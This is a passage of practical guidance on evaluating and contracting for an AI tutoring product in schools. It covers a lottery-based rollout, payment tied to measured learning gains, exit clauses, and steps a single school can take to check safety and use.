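If the tutor passes the evaluation, schools introduce it over two years, and a lottery decides which year groups start first. Schools need time to train staff anyway, and the year groups that start later serve as a comparison group. The first year covers 12,000 pupils and costs £240,000, of which £144,000 is fixed and £96,000 depends on results.

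A single target would make that last part depend heavily on chance. Suppose the company earned the full £96,000 for a measured gain of at least 0.06 SD in the authority's 40 schools. It would miss the payment half the time if the tutor really added 0.06 SD, and receive it about 7% of the time if the tutor added nothing. A sliding scale is fairer. The payment could rise from nothing for a measured gain of zero to the full amount at 0.12 SD, so a gain of 0.06 SD would earn £48,000.

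The payment should depend on the gap between the two groups, counting every pupil offered the tutor. The authority also has duties, such as providing devices and an hour a week. If it fails, it pays a fixed share of the bonus. It should not remove badly run schools from the analysis, because the groups would then no longer be the ones chosen by lottery.

The company must announce changes to the tutor in advance, repeat the checks each change requires, and keep the old version running whenever it needs to be compared with the new one.

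The authority can leave the contract without a penalty if the tutor fails the harm test or a safety check, or if the company hides a change to it. The company must then return and delete pupils' data. Schools keep their ordinary practice software throughout, so pupils still have something to use if the tutor is switched off.

### What a single school can do

A school with 180 pupils in a year group loses little by not running its own trial. Even if it used a lottery to give half of them the tutor and had good data on their earlier scores, it could detect only effects of about 0.30 SD or more, which is larger than most tutors are likely to produce. It should rely on other people's trials to estimate the size of the gain and use its own time to find out whether the tutor is safe and whether pupils use it.

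1. Ask the company for a trial with similar pupils, an unaided test and results for everyone offered the tutor. If there isn't one, treat the purchase as an experiment and pay accordingly.
2. Spend an afternoon on a short version of the paired-question test, using right and wrong answers from pupils' own books.
3. Start with one or two classes for half a term, in supervised lessons. Check each week how many pupils log in and what they type.
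4. Give a short paper quiz every fortnight on what pupils practised. If they do well with the tutor and badly on paper, change how they use it or stop.
5. Ask pupils and teachers to report anything wrong or upsetting, and read 20 conversations a month.
6. Buy for one year at most, with a date in the calendar for deciding whether to renew.

The quizzes can signal a serious problem, but they can't show that the tutor caused an improvement. To find out whether it did, several schools can agree to use the same test and draw lots to decide which of their year groups start using the tutor first.
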